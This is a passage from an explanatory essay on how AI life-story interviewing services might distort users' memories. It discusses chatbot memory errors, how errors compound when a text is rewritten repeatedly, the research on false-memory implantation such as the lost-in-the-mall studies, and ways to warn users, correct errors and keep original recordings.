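Users often have little idea what the notes contain. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 people. The system had created 96% of them without the user asking. CJR also reports that Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, found in 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back memories that users had deleted.

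ChatGPT is a general assistant, whereas people who sign up for a life-story service expect it to take notes. The more relevant problem for them is that deleting a detail from the text may not delete it from the notes. Ruth may cut the shouting from her chapter and assume it is gone. If it remains in the notes, the next session can open with the false detail she rejected. A correction should therefore change the notes as well as the text.

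Researchers have begun to test where errors enter stored memories. *HaluMem* (2025) notes that most earlier tests checked only a system's final answers, which don't show whether the software recorded something wrongly at the start or corrupted a correct note later. Its benchmark separately tests how systems extract memories from a conversation, update them and use them to answer questions. It describes fabricated, wrong, conflicting and missing information as common problems in extraction and updating. Updating is a particular risk for a life story. When Ruth tells the system about the office, it may add a second version while keeping the one with the shouting, overwrite a note it should have kept, or change nothing.

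*Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) uses separate checks for invented content, missing events and missing relations between events. Missing relations are easy to overlook. The notes could correctly record that a patient died and that Ruth cried in the linen room, but leave out that she cried because of the death. A writer working from those notes could then say that Sister Doyle made her cry.

Another approach is to stop a single error from shaping the whole profile. In an example from *RGMem* (2025), a system extracts five correct facts from a conversation about a summer trip to London and invents a sixth, a wish for a romantic weekend in Paris. RGMem builds its general picture of the user from patterns that several facts support, so the invented weekend should have little influence.

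This works for a person's tastes and plans, but less well for a life story. Ruth's first morning happened once, and she may mention the most important event of her life only once, so a filter that favours repetition could discard it. The filter could also keep an error if the system keeps asking about the shouting and Ruth politely goes along with it. After a few sessions, the notes would contain several mentions of the shouting, all prompted by the system, and the error would look like a well-supported pattern.

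Errors can also build up when a model works repeatedly on its own text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tests this mainly by having models repeatedly translate a text into another language and back. In one example, a small Llama model translated an English news article into Thai and back, and small changes in wording, meaning and fact accumulated over the rounds until the text had drifted from the original. Translation gives a model more chances to change the meaning than editing in one language does, and the Llama model is now old. So the results show that such drift can happen, but they don't provide a rate for life stories.

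### An invented example: 50 details over 12 sessions

A calculation with invented numbers shows why small error rates matter when each version builds on the last. Suppose Ruth's story starts with 50 correct details. After each of 12 sessions, the system rewrites the whole story from its previous version, with a 2% chance of altering each detail that is still correct. Later versions never restore an altered detail by chance.

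The chance that a given detail survives all 12 rewrites is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 0.785. The expected number of wrong details at the end is therefore:

50 × (1 − 0.98¹²) ≈ 10.8

More than a fifth of the story is now wrong, although each rewrite left 98% of the correct details alone. Now suppose that Ruth catches 60% of the changes as soon as they appear and has them put right. The chance that a change gets past her is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 per session, which gives:

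50 × (1 − 0.992¹²) ≈ 4.6

Checking prevents more than half of the errors but still leaves nearly five. The real number would probably be higher, because the calculation assumes that Ruth reads the twelfth version as carefully as the first, when she is likely to skim passages she has already approved. A rewrite is also more likely to lose an "I think" than the name of a hospital.

These are errors in the text, and how many of them would become false memories is unknown.

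### Returning to the original recording

The system could instead go back to the recording, or an accurate transcript of it, each time it writes a new version, so an error in the third version would not carry over into the fourth. The table compares the two methods using the same invented numbers.

| | Each version built on the last | Each version built from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong details in the final version | 10.8 | 1.0 |
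| The same, if Ruth catches 60% at once | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Details that are wrong in at least one version, with no checking | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Appearances of wrong details across all 12 versions, with no checking | 72.6 | 12.0 |

Going back to the recording for each rewrite makes the final book much more accurate, because only the errors from the last rewrite remain. If Ruth reads every version, she will still come across just as many different false details as she would if each version built on the last, but she will see them less often. A false detail appears in an average of nearly seven versions (72.6 ÷ 10.8) when each builds on the last, and just over one when each is written from the recording. If repetition strengthens suggestions over months as it does over minutes, using the recording should also be better for her memory.

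It would be safer still not to rewrite passages that Ruth has already approved. If the system only adds the new material from each session, details have fewer chances to change and she has fewer pages to check again.

If the software mishears a number in a recording, it may make the same mistake every time it processes the audio, but the table assumes that errors are independent.

In recordings of later sessions, Ruth may also repeat details that the system suggested. If the AI mentions the shouting in the second session, she may say in the third, "That was the day Sister Doyle shouted at me." A system that checked details only against her recorded words would mark the shouting as accurate, even though the system itself had suggested it.

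The first telling should therefore get extra weight, but it should not overrule everything Ruth says later. People do recall true details in later interviews, and she may yet remember the office. For each detail, the system could record when Ruth first mentioned it and whether a question, summary or draft had already contained it. If she brings up the office in her sixth session and the system had never mentioned one, the detail came from her or from someone outside the interviews. If she first says "shouted" just after a reminder that used the word, the book should go back to "had words".

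## How often people come to remember events that never happened

Most of the errors described so far would change details of a morning Ruth lived through, but if she came to remember a fire on her ward, she would be remembering a whole event that never happened. Psychologists have measured how often suggestion can implant such memories for thirty years, and their figures range from 4% to 70%. People were put under more pressure in some studies than in others, and psychologists also disagree about what counts as a memory.

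### Getting lost in a shopping mall

In the early 1990s, psychologists and therapists argued about whether suggestive therapy could give patients memories of childhood abuse that had never happened. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell's *The Formation of False Memories* (1995) tested the idea with a much milder event. Many later experiments used versions of its procedure, which Drouin and colleagues describe in detail.

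Each participant's parent or older sibling told the researchers three true stories from when the participant was between four and six. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who usually went along, and confirmed that the participant had not got lost there at about the age of five. The researchers used these details to write a fourth story, which was false. In every version, the child got lost in a shopping mall or department store for a long time, cried, got help from an elderly woman, and was reunited with the family.

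The 24 participants received all four stories in a booklet and believed that their relative had supplied every one. They wrote down what they remembered about each event, or that they didn't remember it. Over the next few weeks, the researchers interviewed them twice and asked for as much detail as they could give. Finally, the researchers told them that one story was false and asked them to guess which.

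Six of the 24 people (25%) remembered the false event fully or in part. Loftus and Pickrell said this result proved that people could form such memories, but didn't show what percentage would. The study became standard in psychology textbooks, and expert witnesses discussed it in court. Critics objected that 24 people were too few, that the paper didn't define a "partial" memory, and that only the researchers had judged whether participants were remembering anything.

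### A larger replication

In *Lost in the Mall Again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland, whose average age was 25. They published their plan in advance, defined their categories and asked participants about their own memories.

One participant read that, at the age of five, they had run ahead of their mother in Dunnes Stores in Charleville to choose some sweets. They couldn't find her and started crying, an elderly lady helped, and afterwards mother and child went back for a bar of chocolate. The interviewers, who worked by video call, were friendly but persistent. They encouraged people to imagine and speculate, and if someone remembered nothing, the interviewer might say, "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".

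Two researchers who had not conducted the interview then read each transcript. They counted a memory as full if the person substantially remembered the event, and as partial if the person remembered any of it rather than only speculating. One person with a partial memory vaguely recalled that the elderly lady was really nice and that finding their mother again was a relief. By the second interview, 10 people had full memories and 33 had partial ones, together 35% of the participants, up from 15% in the booklets.

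Just before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants whether they remembered the event. Only 14% said yes. Another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened.

It was reasonable for participants to believe the event had happened, because as far as they knew a close relative had reported it, and getting lost in a shop is common. Murphy and colleagues had to exclude another 63 people, a third of everyone who started, because their relatives said they might really have got lost. The study also had no control group to show how many people would have believed the event had happened without reading the story.

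People with a false memory rated it less clear than the true events, at 3.2 out of 10 on average compared with 6.1. When the interviewers revealed that one story was false, 85% of participants correctly identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But many of the true stories were family favourites, so some people may have found the false one by elimination.

Strangers were easier to convince. Murphy and colleagues had 1,006 people act as jurors and read extracts from the interviews, without warning them that some of the events were false. Even when the person in the extract said they neither remembered nor believed the event, 58% of the jurors who read that extract thought the event had happened. In *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) object that real jurors also hear cross-examination and instructions about how to judge a witness.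 But Ruth's grandchildren would read her memoir without hearing her cross-examined, so they would be much more like the jurors in the study.

### One set of transcripts, five different rates

In 2024, two British psychologists, Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, published a reanalysis of the transcripts that Murphy and colleagues had put online. They explain it in the Scientific American article *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*. They divided the false story into six core details: the person was about five, was lost for a long time, cried, got help from an older woman, found their family again, and was in the shop the story named.

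The 43 people with false memories recalled about one and a half of these six details on average, and even those with full memories averaged only 2.7. According to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, 30% of the 43 recalled none. Two of the ten people with full memories, and 60% of those with partial ones, did not explicitly remember being lost, which was the story's main event.

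Andrews and Brewin also found that about half of the 43 had described a real experience of their own, such as getting lost somewhere else. One participant didn't really remember the suggested event but added that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". Excluding everyone with such an experience would reduce the 43 to 21, or 17% of the participants. Andrews and Brewin also required a minimum of core details and took into account whether people said they remembered the event. Only five people, or 4%, met all their criteria.

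In 2025, Kimberley Wade, Loftus and three colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall*. They argued that because people reconstruct their memories, we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones, along with general knowledge and speculation. They added that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice. Another reply, *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (Murphy and Greene, 2025), criticised the counting method. Drouin and colleagues report two of Murphy and Greene's objections. The method gives the name of the shop as much weight as the fact of being lost, and it includes the child's age, which nobody with a full memory had mentioned.

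The table shows how the rate changes with the definition.

| What counts | People out of 123 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The person says they remember the event or believe it happened | 81 | 66% |
| Researchers find any element of memory | 43 | 35% |
| The person says they remember the event | 17 | 14% |
| Researchers find that the person substantially remembers the event | 10 | 8% |
| The person meets Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 5 | 4% |

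Andrews and Brewin are right that 35% is too high for memories of the whole event. Someone who recalls a kind old lady but not being lost can hardly be said to remember getting lost. But their own figure is probably too low. Suppose someone got lost on a beach as a child and now remembers the same panic in Dunnes Stores. The memory of Dunnes Stores is still false, even though the panic was real. Andrews and Brewin say that the participants clearly distinguished their real experiences from the suggested one. It makes sense to leave out people who did, but someone with a true memory of a similar event may still have formed a false memory from it. Their count would also be easier to interpret if the true stories were counted the same way, since people may recall only two or three details of a real holiday too.

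The researchers also found the transcripts hard to classify. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Murphy's coders scored 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin's scored as low as 0.49 on one measure. Szojka and colleagues point out that psychologists usually want about 0.8, and they doubt that a new team using either set of coding rules would get the same results.

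The participants' own answers avoid this problem, so 14% is the most useful of the five rates for judging how many people felt they remembered the event. But three of the 17 people who make up that 14% had reported the memory from the start and still claimed it after learning that the story was false, so they may really have been lost. Without them, the rate is 14 out of 123, or 11%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 18%.

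People may be stricter than researchers about what they call remembering, but that can't explain most of the gap between 14% and 35% for the false event. The gap for true events was much smaller. People said they remembered 75% of them, while the coders found memories of 87%.

For Ruth's book, the 66% may matter more than any of the stricter figures, because she only has to believe that a fire happened, not remember it, to include it in her memoir.

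### Combining the experiments

In 2017, Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied one set of definitions to 423 interview reports from eight experiments in which researchers suggested to participants that they had experienced events such as a hot-air balloon ride. They classified 30.4% of the reports as false memories. About 22% of the reports fell into two categories of stronger false memory, and 9% were partial false memories. Another 23% of participants accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. The rate of false memories reached 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details, participants had to imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it.

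A year earlier, Brewin and Andrews had reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (2016), which reviewed 22 sets of results. An average of 47% of participants reported some kind of recollection, but this included vague images and speculation. The average was 25% in experiments that excluded images people didn't experience as memories, and 15% in those that also required some confidence in the memory. The three averages come from different groups of experiments, so they don't describe the same people. Brewin and Andrews concluded that 15% was probably an upper limit for full memories.

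Participants were often less convinced than the researchers that they remembered the false event. In one balloon experiment, the researchers found false memories in 36% of participants, but only 20% said they remembered the event. The Irish replication later found a similar gap.

Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that 15% couldn't be an upper limit. Some of the experiments in the review used conditions designed to keep false memories rare. In a typical experiment, a graduate student meets a volunteer a few times over a week or two, whereas a therapist may spend months on the same suggestion with a client who is looking for an explanation of their problems. Nash and colleagues also argued that even 15% would be alarming, since regulators would quickly withdraw a drug that harmed that share of the people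 who took it.

An average from brief experiments can't set a limit on what longer or stronger suggestion might do. The prediction that more sessions would produce more false memories is untested, because the experiments ended after two or three interviews. Life-story services run longer and have no reason to spend every session on one event, as the interviewers in these experiments did, so neither the 15% nor the 30% figure can be applied to them.

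### The 70% figure

The highest well-known rate comes from Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter's *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (2015). Shaw and Porter told some of their 60 students that, between the ages of 11 and 14, they had committed a theft or an assault that brought them into contact with the police. They told the others about an emotional event that was not a crime, such as a dog attack. The students' parents had confirmed that none of these events had happened.

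Over three interviews about a week apart, the interviewers used techniques known to produce false confessions. They claimed to have solid evidence, left long silences, put the students under social pressure and had them picture the scene. Shaw and Porter judged that, by the end, 70% of the students accused of a crime had a rich false memory of it. Some described the police officers.

Wade and two colleagues later recoded the interviews using definitions that separated remembering an event from accepting or imagining it. The rate fell to between 26% and 30%, depending on the definition, close to the rate Scoboria and colleagues had found. Shaw defended the broader definition, arguing that memories and beliefs are hard to separate sharply and that the distinction matters less for false confessions, since either may lead someone to confess.

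Some of the memories may also have been partly true. Brewin and Andrews note that the published examples included ordinary teenage scuffles, and that almost half of the 11- to 17-year-olds in a large British survey admitted to at least one criminal act. The parents may not have known about everything their children did. The 70% is a poor estimate of how often people form false memories, though it shows how readily people under pressure will describe and elaborate on something that never happened.

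### What it takes to implant an event

These experiments don't show that a stray remark can implant a false memory of an event. Szojka and colleagues stress how much the researchers had to arrange. The researchers gave participants a complete story with a beginning, a crisis and a happy ending, said it came from a trusted relative, and placed it among true stories. Participants had no reason to suspect a trick, and they had to try repeatedly to recall the event.

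An AI interviewer could reproduce many of these conditions even if nobody intended it to. No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI interviewer can implant a memory of a whole childhood event, so the comparison is an inference.

A relative's assurance that the event happened is the condition that software can't supply by itself. Participants had good reason to trust a parent, who was there when they were small and had nothing to gain from misleading them. Ruth has no such reason to believe an AI interviewer that asks about a fire she has never mentioned, though she might believe it if it presented the fire as something she had told it herself.

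People are also more likely to form a false memory of an event if it is plausible. In a small experiment by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues, 3 of 20 people came to remember getting lost in a mall, but none came to remember having an enema. In a larger one, 22% remembered a plausible religious event and 6% an implausible one. People can come to remember unusual events too, as the balloon rides show, but this may take a doctored photograph or more work from the interviewer. An AI interviewer's errors will often be plausible, because many of them come from mixing up true information. For example, a fire that another nurse lived through would fit easily into Ruth's career.

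People accept a suggested event more easily when it includes details from their own lives. In one experiment, Tanya Desjardins and Scoboria suggested to students that they had once put slime in a teacher's desk. When the story included personal details, such as the teacher's name, 68% reported some recollection of the event, compared with 36% when it did not. Researchers have to ask relatives for such details, but an AI interviewer collects them in every session.

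People are much more likely to report remembering an event if they are asked to imagine it. Across the experiments that Brewin and Andrews reviewed, an average of 46% of participants reported some recollection when researchers had them picture the event, compared with 27% when researchers did not. Those experiments differed in other ways too, but Ira Hyman and Joel Pentland also found more memories among people who imagined the event when they compared the two approaches directly. They suggested to each student that the student had spilled a punch bowl at a wedding. Of those who imagined the scene, 25% reported a clear memory of it, compared with 9% of those who only thought about it.

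Participants' own ratings, however, were no higher in experiments that used guided imagining. The researchers may therefore have counted some descriptions as memories when people were only describing what they had just pictured. Interviewing software could make the same mistake. If it asks Ruth to picture the smoke and she does, it may write the smoke into her chapter as something she remembered. Picturing a scene is a good way to recall something that happened, and the cognitive interview relies on it, but an AI interviewer should use it only for events that Ruth has said she remembers.

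Finally, most experimenters pressed people to try harder. When James Ost and colleagues used an interview designed to avoid this, 23% of their 31 students still gave some false report, but only one student (3%) had a full false memory. The study was small, and other differences may have contributed to the low rate. The replication's interviewers didn't threaten or accuse anyone, and a life-story service wouldn't either. But when Ruth can't remember something, a patient, friendly chatbot might still say "it might come back to you." If she takes that to mean there is a memory to find, she may keep searching until she produces one.

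Szojka and colleagues wrote mainly about allegations of child sexual abuse. They argue that the mall experiments are a poor guide to such cases because abuse is much less plausible to a child who has not experienced it, and because real victims are often reluctant to speak. These objections apply much less to life stories. Someone who talks to a friendly interviewer about an ordinary childhood event, with a relative's account to start from and little at stake, is doing something close to what participants in the mall experiments did.

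### When a relative remembers wrongly

The closest match to those experiments would be a relative's honest mistake. Suppose Ruth's brother Michael, who is 79, uses the service to contribute a story about a day at the seaside when Ruth was five. He writes that she wandered off along the beach and that a woman selling ice creams brought her back in tears. In fact, their cousin Jean got lost, not Ruth. The system adds the story to its notes and asks Ruth, "Michael told me about the day you got lost on the beach. What do you remember?"

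Ruth now has a trusted relative's account of a plausible event, with personal details, and the question is worded as if the event happened. Michael's other stories about her may all be true, which would make this one more convincing. If the system then asks her to picture the beach, or returns to the subject in the next session, it will have repeated most of the mall procedure.

Ruth is in some ways worse off than the people in the experiments. Their relatives had told the researchers that the event never happened, and the researchers told them the truth at the end. Michael sincerely believes his story, so he will confirm it if Ruth phones him to check, and nobody in the service knows there is anything to correct.

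Relatives make such mistakes, and they may not know about things that happened when they weren't there. Brewin and Andrews cite research in which parents and children often disagreed about stressful events in the child's life. People's accounts of their own childhoods matched those of independent observers better than those of their parents. A parent in an experiment may have forgotten that a child got lost, and a brother may remember the wrong child getting lost. Ruth's daughter wasn't yet born in 1973, so she can only pass on what she has heard.

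Suppose relatives contribute 1,000 stories to a service, and 20 of the stories mistakenly describe something that happened to somebody else. If the storytellers responded as people did in the Irish replication, about 3 of the 20 would say they remembered the event, and another 10 would believe it happened without remembering it. A service that didn't press people or ask them to imagine things would probably produce fewer false memories, but it might not reduce false beliefs as much, since people may accept a relative's story without any pressure.

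The system shouldn't ignore what relatives say, because most of their stories will be true and some will bring back memories Ruth would be glad to have. It could first ask Michael whether he saw the event himself and how sure he is that the child was Ruth. It could then ask Ruth an open question about days at the seaside and let her finish before mentioning his story. If she hasn't brought it up, the system could say, "Michael has a memory of a child getting lost on the beach, and he thinks it was you. Does that match anything you remember, or not?" Ruth would then know whose memory it is and could say no without contradicting her brother.

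If Ruth remembers nothing, the book can still include the story, attributed to Michael: "My brother says I got lost on the beach when I was five. I don't remember it." Jean's children may read that and recognise whose story it is.

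## Warning users and correcting false memories

Suppose one of Jean's children recognises the beach story, but Ruth already remembers it as her own. In experiments, warnings to prevent false memories and corrections to undo them often work well. But the researchers knew what was false because they had made it up, and Ruth's family would first have to find out what was false.

### Warnings before and after a misleading text

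A warning given before a misleading text helps people look for errors as they read, while one given afterwards can only help them separate what they witnessed from what they read. In 1982, Edith Greene, Loftus and a colleague warned some participants that parts of a crime report might be wrong because the police cadet who wrote it was inexperienced. The warning reduced the misinformation effect when people heard it before reading the report, but not when they heard it afterwards.

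Later experiments gave better results for late warnings. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which people received a warning just before the memory test. The table shows the averages from the papers that compared warned and unwarned people.

| | No warning | Late warning |
|---|---|---|
| True detail remembered, misled people | 51.5% | 63.3% |
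| True detail remembered, others | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| False detail reported, misled people | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| False detail reported, others | 17.7% | 19.5% |

Without a warning, misled people remembered the true detail about 23 percentage points less often than people who weren't misled. With a warning, the gap was about 8 points. The gap in false reports shrank from about 25 points to 9, so just over a third of the effect remained on both measures.

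Blank and Launay's main estimate is that warnings cut the effect to 43% of its original size. They divided the odds ratio with warnings by the odds ratio without them (1.47 ÷ 3.40 = 0.43). This makes the remaining effect look larger than it was, because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect.

Warnings can also make people doubt things they remember correctly, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In the table, people who had not been misled remembered the true detail 3.3 points less often after a warning. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is a reason not to put warnings on every page of a memoir.

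*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a more recent meta-analysis, also found that late warnings reduce the misinformation effect. It found that early memory tests had no significant overall influence, so the retrieval-enhanced suggestibility described earlier may appear only under some conditions. Higham (2017) points out that late warnings removed the effect completely in some experiments and left a strong one in others. Timing may partly explain the difference. In one pair of experiments, a warning worked when it came soon after the misleading text, but not when the warning and the test both came a day later.

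Early warnings also seem to help people who have to recall an event more than once, according to Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020). Blank and Launay left early warnings out of their analysis because the police can rarely predict when a witness will come across false information. A life-story service can predict this because it controls when Ruth sees a summary.

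A late warning also can't help people recover a true detail they no longer remember. Study participants had witnessed the event minutes or, at most, weeks before, whereas Ruth has forgotten the office. A warning might lead her to drop the shouting, but it probably wouldn't help her remember the office.

### Does "AI can make mistakes" count as a warning?

Blank and Launay sorted the warnings by how much they revealed. The last column shows what each kind might look like in a life-story service.

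| What the warning reveals | Example from an experiment | Possible version for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| There may be errors | The cadet was inexperienced | "This summary may contain mistakes." |
| There are errors | Some things in the questions were not in the slides | "This summary contains mistakes." |
| None of the test answers is in the text | No question has its correct answer in the story | "Answer from memory. Nothing in the summary will help." |
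| Which detail is wrong | The woman did not have cereal for breakfast | "You didn't say that Sister Doyle shouted." |

More specific warnings did not work significantly better than vague ones, but the comparison was too weak to show that the two are equally effective. For example, only two papers included warnings that named the false detail. Blank and Launay expected vague warnings to be less effective and thought that a larger set of studies might show this.

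Explaining why the false information was there made a clearer difference. In three papers, researchers told people the purpose and design of the experiment before the memory test, and no significant misinformation effect remained. By a stricter calculation, though, the advantage over other warnings was only borderline. *Protecting against misinformation* reports a similar result for pairs of witnesses who unknowingly saw different versions of a crime on the same screen, then misled each other when they discussed it. An extended warning stopped them from adopting each other's errors, while two other methods only reduced the problem.

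The standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" most resembles the warning about the cadet, which failed when it came late. Even that warning was about one particular report, and people took a memory test soon afterwards. A notice at the bottom of a screen covers everything the system writes, and Ruth will have stopped noticing it by the third session. It also doesn't specify what kind of mistake to expect, so she might think of wrong dates for the moon landing, when the software is more likely to have changed her own words. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a notice protects users' memories, and there is little reason to rely on it.

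A better warning would appear just above the summary and explain how errors get in: "Software wrote this from your recording. It sometimes makes your words stronger, or turns 'I suppose' into a fact. Please check the three places marked in yellow." Its timing and explanation are modeled on warnings that worked, but it is also untested.

### Reversing suggested childhood events

Warnings about a film or slides concern small details, but *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could give up false memories of whole events without being told which of their memories were false.

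According to the University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers worked, 52 people took part. With help from the participants' parents, the team presented each person with two real childhood events and two plausible false ones, such as getting lost, running away or being in a car accident. Everyone had three interviews. Some interviewers were friendly and said the parents had supplied the stories. Others also had people picture the scene, praised the details they gave and urged them to try harder.

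*Memories of Something That Never Happened* (FernUniversität in Hagen, 2021) describes how the researchers then tried to correct the memories in two steps. First, they asked participants to consider whether each memory was really their own or might come from a photograph or a relative's story. Then they explained that repeatedly recalling childhood memories can lead people to remember things that never happened, and asked whether any of the four events now seemed false.

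| Stage | False memories, mild suggestion | False memories, strong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| First interview | about 15% | about 25% |
| Third interview | 27% | 56% |
| After both corrective steps | about 15% | about 25% |
| One year later | 5% overall | 5% overall |

The corrective steps therefore undid the increase from the repeated interviews, but not the false memories people had reported at the start. The researchers had told everyone the truth by the time of the last row, so that row reflects this as well as the two steps.

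Participants endorsed true events more often than false ones throughout, and the corrective steps affected their answers about true events less. They may have guessed that the interviewers now wanted them to reject something, but if they had only been trying to please them, they should have rejected true events about as readily as false ones.

False beliefs were harder to shift than the table suggests. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report in *Unringing the bell* that about 60% of the strong-suggestion group still accepted the false event after both steps. A year later, about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered it. Some of them may have been right, since parents can forget that a child once got lost.

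In 2025, Wachendörfer and colleagues repeated the experiment by Oeberst and colleagues, and again both steps reduced false memories without harming true ones. *Zur Aufhebung von Scheinerinnerungen*, a German commentary on the first study, calls the original results rare and says they would be useful if they held up in practice, but argues that the method needs more testing before police or courts use it.

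A short lesson about memory can also help with details, though not by much. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) reports that people who watched a video about the sources of memories and how false ones arise had a smaller misinformation effect than people who watched one about musical instruments. Their confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy. In the first of two experiments, they were correct on 64% of the details they had been misled about, compared with 59% for the others, according to *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025).

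### When the false event seems to be one's own answer

Bücken and her team then tested a longer lesson in a situation much closer to reading a wrong AI summary. They asked students whether each of 20 events had happened to them in childhood. A week later, they showed 294 of the students five events and told them they had confirmed all five earlier. In fact, each student had denied one of them, either breaking something valuable in a shop or losing their swimming trunks in a pool. The students pictured each event and rated how firmly they believed and remembered it. At this stage, 18.4% reported believing or remembering the event they had denied.

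The next day, about half of the students had memory training. They watched a video about false memories and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard about and imagined. The rest learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained students and 25.2% of the others believed or remembered the false event, so the training had no effect. The rate had gone up in both groups.

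Most of these were beliefs, and only 5.1% of the trained students and 2.9% of the others had what the researchers defined as a false memory. When the researchers revealed that one event was false, 69% of the trained students and 62% of the others correctly identified it. The difference was not significant. Students who were less sure in the first session that the event had never happened were more likely to give a detailed false report later. A few of them may have experienced the event and forgotten it.

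Bücken and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too easy or may have tried to teach too much at once. They also suspect that people find a false event harder to question when they think they reported it themselves. They did not test this directly, because they had no comparison group that was told the event came from their parents. Another possible reason is that their students practised on unrelated videos, whereas Oeberst's interviewers asked about the source of each childhood memory.

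A general question about sources would not show Ruth the error. If the system says, "You told me that Sister Doyle shouted," and then asks whether the memory might come from a photograph or a relative, she can honestly say no. She needs to hear the recording, which would show her that she never said "shouted."

### Telling people the truth

The simplest correction is to tell people exactly what was false. Greene and colleagues did this at the end of the second interview with the 123 people in the Irish replication of the mall experiment. They told each participant that the research team, not the participant's relative, had invented the story about getting lost. They also explained the purpose of the study and how memory can go wrong, and took care not to rush the conversation.

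They also pointed out that people can remember things they no longer believe in, such as Father Christmas coming down the chimney. Participants then answered separate questions about memory and belief, and answered them again by email three days later.

| | Before the truth | Straight after | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they remembered the event | 13.8% (17 of 123) | 11% (13 of 118) | 6% (6 of 101) |
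| Said they believed it happened | 52% (64 of 123) | 6.8% (8 of 118) | 8% (8 of 101) |

Belief dropped sharply at once, but memory faded more slowly. The two rows overlap after the debriefing because the researchers then asked everyone about belief, whereas before it they had asked only those who didn't remember the event. The share who remembered or believed the event, which counts each person only once, fell from 66% to 14%, and then to 12%.

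Four of the six people who still reported a memory after three days no longer believed it. The other two seem to have got lost on some other occasion, so their memories may have been partly true. Psychologists call memories like the first four people's "nonbelieved memories". The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget had one for most of his life. He could still picture his nurse fighting off a kidnapper long after he learned that she had made the story up.

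A nonbelieved memory is less worrying than a believed one because people are less likely to act on it, but it isn't necessarily harmless. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* (Burnell, Nash and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who vividly remembered an accident in which a piece of metal flew into his eye. After a doctor found no metal in his eye, the man concluded that the accident had never happened. Ruth might similarly accept that Sister Doyle didn't shout but still feel a flash of resentment when she thinks of her.

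Vivid memories were harder to correct. People who still reported a memory straight after the debriefing had earlier rated its richness at 3.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.7 among those who didn't. If the same is true of life stories, a chapter that describes a false event in vivid detail could leave a memory that persists even after someone corrects it.

Greene and colleagues had no comparison group that never learned the truth, and their study ended after three days. Still, it is hard to see what besides learning the truth could have reduced belief so sharply within a few minutes.

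### Why a life story is harder to correct

Greene and colleagues could tell participants with confidence that the event had not happened, and say who had made it up. They point out that this is often impossible outside a laboratory. For example, Ruth's daughter can't tell her that Sister Doyle never shouted, because the daughter doesn't know whether it happened.

If she said so anyway and was wrong, she would be adding a false suggestion of her own. The experiment with the kidnapping video showed that repeatedly telling people something did not happen can lead them to leave out real events. Relatives who correct a story may also be less certain than they sound. After the mall replication, one informant with four children admitted it would be easy to muddle "which child did that happen to".

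Unlike a therapist or police officer who made no recordings, a life-story service that has kept its files can show where a detail came from, even when nobody can say whether the detail is true. In research on news stories, people often go on relying on a claim after a correction, such as the claim that arson caused a fire, but they are less likely to do so if they also learn why the claim was wrong. Telling Ruth that the software changed "had words" to "shouted" should therefore help more than telling her only that "shouted" may not be right.

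The other difficulty is that the book can repeat the suggestion long after the debriefing. If Ruth's family corrects her but not the book, she may reread the chapter or hear a grandson read it aloud, and each time she will encounter the shouting again with no correction beside it. Participants in the mall experiment, by contrast, did not take home a written copy of the false story.

### Keeping the records that a correction needs

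Oral historians, who record people's memories for archives, already have practices that would help. They generally treat the recording as the primary record of an interview and the transcript as a guide to it. The Oral History Association, the American professional body, advises interviewers to start preserving original recordings as soon as they make them. An archive normally keeps an unedited master, lets people use copies, and notes who asked the questions, when and where. If the speaker later corrects something, the archive keeps the correction alongside the original.

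Some oral historians also value mistakes. In 1949, police killed Luigi Trastulli, a young steelworker in the Italian town of Terni, at a protest against NATO. Alessandro Portelli found that many people there placed his death in the street fighting that followed mass layoffs in 1953. He argued that the wrong date showed what the death had come to mean to the town. That is a good reason to keep Ruth's own mistakes on record, but an error that software introduced reveals nothing about her.

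An AI interviewer needs to keep its questions as well as the audio of Ruth's answers, because her "I suppose they did" makes no sense without the question before it. The service should also keep every summary, draft and stored note, with its date. The family should be able to download all of this, including the recordings, because the QR codes in a printed book won't work if the company closes and its recordings are lost.

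### Tracing a suspect detail

Suppose Ruth's daughter reads the chapter and doesn't remember the shouting from the story her mother used to tell. She could trace the detail in five steps. If Ruth is the one with doubts, she should start with the third step, since the first two would have her read and hear about the shouting again. Nobody appears to have tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Recover the first recording. The daughter listens to Ruth's earliest account of the morning, including the interviewer's questions, and doesn't rely on the transcript. She hears "had words". This step needs no theory of memory, because it establishes only what Ruth said.

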